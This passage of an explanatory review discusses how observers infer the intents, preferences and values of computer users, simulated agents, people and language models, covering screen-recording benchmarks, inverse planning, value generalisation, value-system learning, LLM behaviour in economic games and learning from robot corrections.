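| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.6 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 43.8 | 28.0 |

Random guessing would get 25 per cent of the four-choice questions right. None of the models were trained on these users, so 71 per cent is a respectable result. But it probably overstates how well the models can anticipate a user, because each clip shows the user pursuing the intent from start to finish. If a progress bar appears in the last frames, the model only has to recognise it. The models were less accurate when Yang and colleagues showed them only the first part of each clip.

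The models were much worse at judging how the user's work was going. The best one chose the user's state correctly from nine options, such as exploring, debugging or frustration, in 44.6 per cent of clips. The models often mistook frustration for purposeful work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 9 per cent of the moments when a user needed help.

Knowing the user's intent helps a lot in choosing the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 55.0 per cent of the time from the video alone, 62.2 per cent with the user's state added, and 82.8 per cent with both the state and the intent added. The supplied intents were correct, so an assistant relying on its own guesses would gain less.

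Screen recordings are also very private, which is a reason to process them on the user's own device. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, make this practical by using a small model to summarise each interaction and a second, fine-tuned model to extract the intent from the summaries. Together, the two models did better than large models without such tuning.

### Making the choice

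The options can also be combined. In Doering and colleagues' town, the network did about as well as the planner on familiar agents in the middle of a walk, but much worse once the route revealed the goal. One design worth testing would use a network's estimate of the agent's preferences as the planner's prior. If the rules of the environment change often, a language model could rewrite the planner's description of the rules while the estimated preferences stay the same.

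| Question | Trained network | Inverse planner | Planner written by a language model | Programs written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much data is there? | Needs thousands of episodes, from many agents | Can work with one episode; past ones improve the prior | Can work with one episode | Can work with about 20 steps |
| Are the dynamics known? | Not required, but training must cover them | Required, along with a realistic model of movement | Required in words | A description is enough |
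| Are the goals open-ended? | Predicts only the targets chosen for training | Considers only the goals on its list | The language model can write a new list for each situation | Needs no list, but may miss the goal |
| How fast must it be? | One pass per prediction | Milliseconds with precomputed distances, slower if it must plan for each goal | Slow to set up | Slow at first, then fast |
| Does someone need an explanation? | Weak, even with named outputs, unless edits to them work as expected | A probability for each goal | A probability for each goal, and rules that a person can check | Readable code, which may describe the behaviour without explaining it |

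## Inferring the values of people and language models

A researcher can check the observer's inferences about a simulated agent against the agent's stored reward function. There is no such record for a person, so labels for goals or beliefs exist only if people supply them, as the computer users in Yang and colleagues' recordings did by thinking aloud.

There is also no complete list of the goals a person might have. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) describes a partial safeguard for robots that people can correct by hand. If every correction looks irrelevant to the goals on the robot's list, the person probably wants something that isn't on it.

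People also make systematic mistakes, as well as the random ones that a softmax model allows for. A person who misunderstands how a machine works will make the same serious mistake every time. Langley and colleagues report a remedy by Reddy and colleagues that, like the learned planners of Shah and colleagues, depends on tasks with known rewards. The observer uses these tasks to infer what the person misunderstands, then takes that into account when inferring their reward on a new task.

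Even an observer that overcame all this would see little of what a person values, because most of it rarely affects what they do.

### Three claims about a person

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. An observer might correctly predict that this person will buy cigarettes tomorrow but still be wrong about their preferences and about what they would endorse. Estimating their preferences is harder than predicting the purchase, because the observer must work out how much they value smoking compared with money or health, and the estimate should still hold if the price of cigarettes doubles. Knowing what they would endorse is harder still, because it depends on what they would want if they knew the facts, which is probably to stop smoking.

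### Observers that predict like people

When there are no labels, researchers can compare the observer with human observers. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) did this in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, using an observer modelled on human memory. It stores what it has seen an agent do as separate memories and relies more on recent and frequent ones. With the standard settings, an event from four steps ago adds half as much to a memory's strength as one from the previous step. The observer bases its predictions on a weighted average of the outcomes it recalls.

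The agents were programs that had learned by trial and error to find the most valuable of four objects on a grid. On simple maps the favourite object was at most one step further away than the nearest alternative, and on complex maps it was at least four steps further. After 500 episodes of observation, the observer correctly predicted which object an agent would take on a new map 60 per cent of the time on simple maps and 35 per cent on complex ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On complex maps the agents often took a nearby object by mistake, which made them harder to predict.

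Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave the same task to 198 people, who each watched 20 episodes and made predictions on six new maps. The participants also did worse on complex maps than on simple ones, and their average accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's at any level of difficulty.

This is weak evidence that the observer reasons as people do. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the accuracies were equal, and even if they were, people and the observer could have been right on different maps. The observer had also seen 25 times as many episodes. A perfect match would still only show that the observer agrees with people about some simple programs. The experiment didn't test whether the observer could work out what the 198 people valued. An observer that matches people will share their mistakes about an agent, although it could help a robot anticipate what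 bystanders expect it to do.

A second experiment, which used object swaps like those in ToMnet's false-belief test, shows another risk, that an observer can mistake random movement for knowledge. Agents that moved at random seldom went back to their favourite object's old position, so the observer treated them as if they had seen the swap.

### From a few values to many

Even an observer that interpreted every action perfectly would have to infer how people value situations they have never faced, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. For example, he would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. New technologies and unprecedented disasters raise the same problem on a larger scale. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify uses other listeners' tastes to predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like. De Font-Reaulx doubts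 that this works for highly personal situations, and it can't work for events that have never happened. The problem also grows as systems become more capable, because they can affect more outcomes and need to know how people value them.

Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. The cousin surely values health, and a scorpion threatens it. People value many things because of what those things lead to, so an observer that knows some of a person's values can infer others. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

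V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself and the sum runs over the other outcomes it affects. The impact on x is the expected value of x if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen, according to the person's own beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she believes that it cuts her risk of flu from 20 to 5 per cent, and that the time and discomfort of going to the clinic are as bad for her as losing 5 points. Since she goes anyway, avoiding flu must be worth at least 5 / 0.15, or about 33 points, to her. The observer can now predict how she would value a situation it has never seen her face. If an outbreak at her office would raise an unvaccinated person's risk from 20 to 50 per cent, then before her vaccination she would have valued it at −10 points or lower.

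Inverse reinforcement learning could easily miss this. It might infer from Miriam's choice to get the vaccine that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu, and it would predict that she would get the vaccine even if she learned that it didn't work this year.

The scorpion is an easy case because everything the cousin is likely to value counts against it. The choice is harder for an elderly patient who values both long life and independence, and who could have a treatment that would prolong their life but mean living in a nursing home. We can tell from the structure that both values matter here, but not which matters more.

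Inconsistent values are a more serious problem. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no function V can represent all three preferences. Langley and colleagues warn that people's preferences may be incoherent and that their goals change over time. A milder case is a man who fears flu and trusts the vaccine but never gets vaccinated. The formula can fit him if r(vaccinated) is very negative, perhaps because he hates needles, but he may just keep putting it off. If the observer can adjust r whenever a prediction fails, the formula can fit any set of values and therefore predicts nothing.

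The argument therefore works only if people value fairly few things for their own sake and the observer can tell which. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies that explain motivation as a calculation of expected value. These studies support the idea that people often reason as Miriam does, but they don't show that a person's values are consistent with one another. He also presents no experiment in which an observer infers values this way.

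Two structures can also fit the observed behaviour equally well. Miriam may want to avoid being ill, or she may want to avoid infecting her elderly father. Her trip to the clinic supports both explanations, but they predict different behaviour for the year after her father moves abroad.

### Right behaviour, wrong weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a clear example of this ambiguity. Its method starts with a list of named values, such as comfort. Experts first compare pairs of trajectories and say how much better one is than the other on each value, and a network learns a reward function for each value from these comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weight a particular agent gives each value by matching how often the agent takes each action in each state.

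In the first test, simulated firefighters weighed professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. In the second test, simulated drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and weighed sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The last column of the table shows how often the learned weights ranked two random trajectories correctly.

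| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |

In every case, the planner with the learned weights chose the same routes as the driver, apart from ties. But the method gave sustainability a weight of 0.15 for the driver in the second row, who didn't care about it. Faster routes in this network also tend to take less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time looks much like one who wants to save fuel.

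The error would matter if conditions changed. For example, if the driver switched to a car whose energy use did not track travel time, the learned weights would predict energy-saving detours that the driver would never make. The observer could correct the weights only by watching choices where saving time means using more fuel.

The test conditions also favoured the method. The simulated drivers maximised a weighted sum of the listed values, and the method used their exact policies instead of a limited set of recorded trips. The comparisons between trajectories were exact, and everyone meant the same thing by "comfort". No one has yet tested the method on sequences of real people's decisions.

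### Language models in questionnaires and games

Researchers can at least compare what real people say with what they do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI system predicted people's choices about risk better, on average, from their earlier choices than from their own descriptions of their preferences. Just two earlier choices, if well selected, were as useful as a description.

Researchers have begun to make the same comparison for language models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models had similar preferences over both questions and occupational tasks. However, the design measures only what a model picks, which can reflect poor reasoning as well as preferences.

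Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate a model's preferences from its decision-making errors. They had three mid-sized models play three games, each against a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. In the public goods game, players can give up tokens to produce a larger joint gain. In the collective-risk game, they may lose money unless together they contribute enough. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The prompt also describes the environmental effects of the moves. Each model played 500 versions of each game under 24 personas, which are instructions about what to value, and without any persona.

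The method scores an outcome by

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + gE,

leaving out a constant scale. X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and g say how much the model cares about earnings, equality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the concern for earnings. The method also allows the model to choose inconsistently, discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, repeat its last move or pick at random. Bayesian inference estimates the weights and these habits together. A small contribution, for example, may come from a low a or from a failure to look ahead.

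For comparison, Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide money with someone else. Most were adapted from behavioural economics. The answers measure the models' stated preferences, although the models made choices instead of giving opinions.

Without a persona, the two sets of estimates disagreed sharply. In the one-off choices, all three models weighted their own earnings and the other party's about equally (a was about 0.5), but in the games a was close to zero. If a token given up in the public goods game returns 0.6 to the giver, a net loss of 0.4, and 0.8 to the partner, then ignoring equality and the environment, a player should give it up when 0.8a > 0.4(1 − a), or a > 1/3. The estimates from the one-off choices therefore predict that the models would give up the token, while those from the games predict that they would keep it. The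 models also gave the environment more weight in the one-off choices than in the games.

Difficulty with planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted. Their partners sometimes did well too, but this isn't evidence of altruism, because in the collective-risk game a selfish player who prevents a loss protects both players.

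The estimates carried over between games much better. Abels and colleagues found that a persona's inferred weights in one game generally predicted its weights in another about as well as its instructions did, and better than the one-off choices did, especially for earnings and the environment. They also applied each fitted model, with its weights and habits, to a new game without adjustment. It usually predicted the language model's next move at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the instructions. Models fitted to the collective-risk game predicted the other two games best. Those fitted to the common-pool game did less well, and they predicted the overall balance of outcomes in the public goods game worse than the perfect planner did.

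A predictor that assumes perfect planning is easy to outperform when players make mistakes, and transferring the habits along with the weights makes it hard to tell which of them improved the predictions. The agreement between weights from separate games is better evidence that a preference carried over, but it was incomplete. Models instructed to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the last game, or the formula for U may describe that game badly.

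Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and habits together doesn't guarantee a unique split between them. They also used only one wording for each game and persona. This matters because the way researchers elicit a language model's preferences affects how far those preferences differ from its behaviour, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) discusses. The formula may also be too simple. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which infers people's social values from their choices, found that extra parameters were worth the added complexity because simpler models missed important distinctions.

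### When and how people correct a robot

A person who corrects a robot reveals something by the moment they step in as well as by what they change. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They turned each correction into two kinds of comparison:

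- **How the person corrected:** the new path is better than the one the robot had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matched points.
- **When the person stepped in:** the robot's behaviour got steadily worse in the person's eyes until the correction, or it improved for a while and then got worse.

A network learned a value function from these comparisons. This required assuming only that the person preferred the corrected path to the robot's plan, not that the corrected path was the best possible.

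Nobody can observe the person's real value function, so Wang and Fitzgerald used two substitute tests. One was to infer the task's target position from about 2,500 candidates, and the other was to predict how soon the person would step in. The table shows results from their model-selection runs. The goal error is the KL divergence from a distribution centred on the true target, and lower is better in both columns.

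| Comparisons used | Goal error | Error in time to correction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| New path against plan, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| New path against plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Improvement, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The details of the new path were most useful for finding the target, and the timing was most useful for predicting the next correction. A version that kept one value function of each kind did not differ significantly from the better single function on either test. It also did about as well on people absent from its training data, which suggests that people correct this robot in similar ways.

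These results are evidence that the method can predict when people will intervene and estimate what they want in a specific task, but much weaker evidence that it can infer their values. The method still needed labels, since it trained on the true target positions and also received them when predicting the time to a correction. It was tested on new participants, but with the same arm and type of task. The robot also never acted on what it had learned, so we don't know whether people would have had to correct it less often if it had.

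### What a person would endorse

None of these studies tests whether an observer knows what a person would endorse. A more accurate forecast of the smoker's purchases wouldn't reveal what the smoker would endorse, because the purchases depend on a false belief.

De Font-Reaulx's formula keeps values separate from beliefs, which suggests how an observer might make a first guess. Suppose a smoker values smoking in itself at 10 and serious illness at −200, and thinks smoking adds 1 percentage point to the risk of illness. Smoking is then worth 10 − 2 = 8. If the true increase were 20 points, the same values would give 10 − 40 = −30. The observer could predict that the smoker would rather not smoke if they knew the facts, and a researcher could test this by telling them.

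A smoker who knows the risks and badly wants to quit may go on buying cigarettes. An observer that learns only from choices would conclude that the smoker prefers to smoke, but their stated wish to quit would be closer to what they endorse. Choices may predict later choices better than statements do, as they did for risk, but that doesn't make them a better guide to what someone would want on reflection.

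De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help the smoker smoke. At a minimum, a test of endorsement would have to show people the values the observer inferred and how an assistant would act on those values, give people the relevant facts, and let them object. The test would also have to be repeated later, because people can change their minds or agree too readily the first time.
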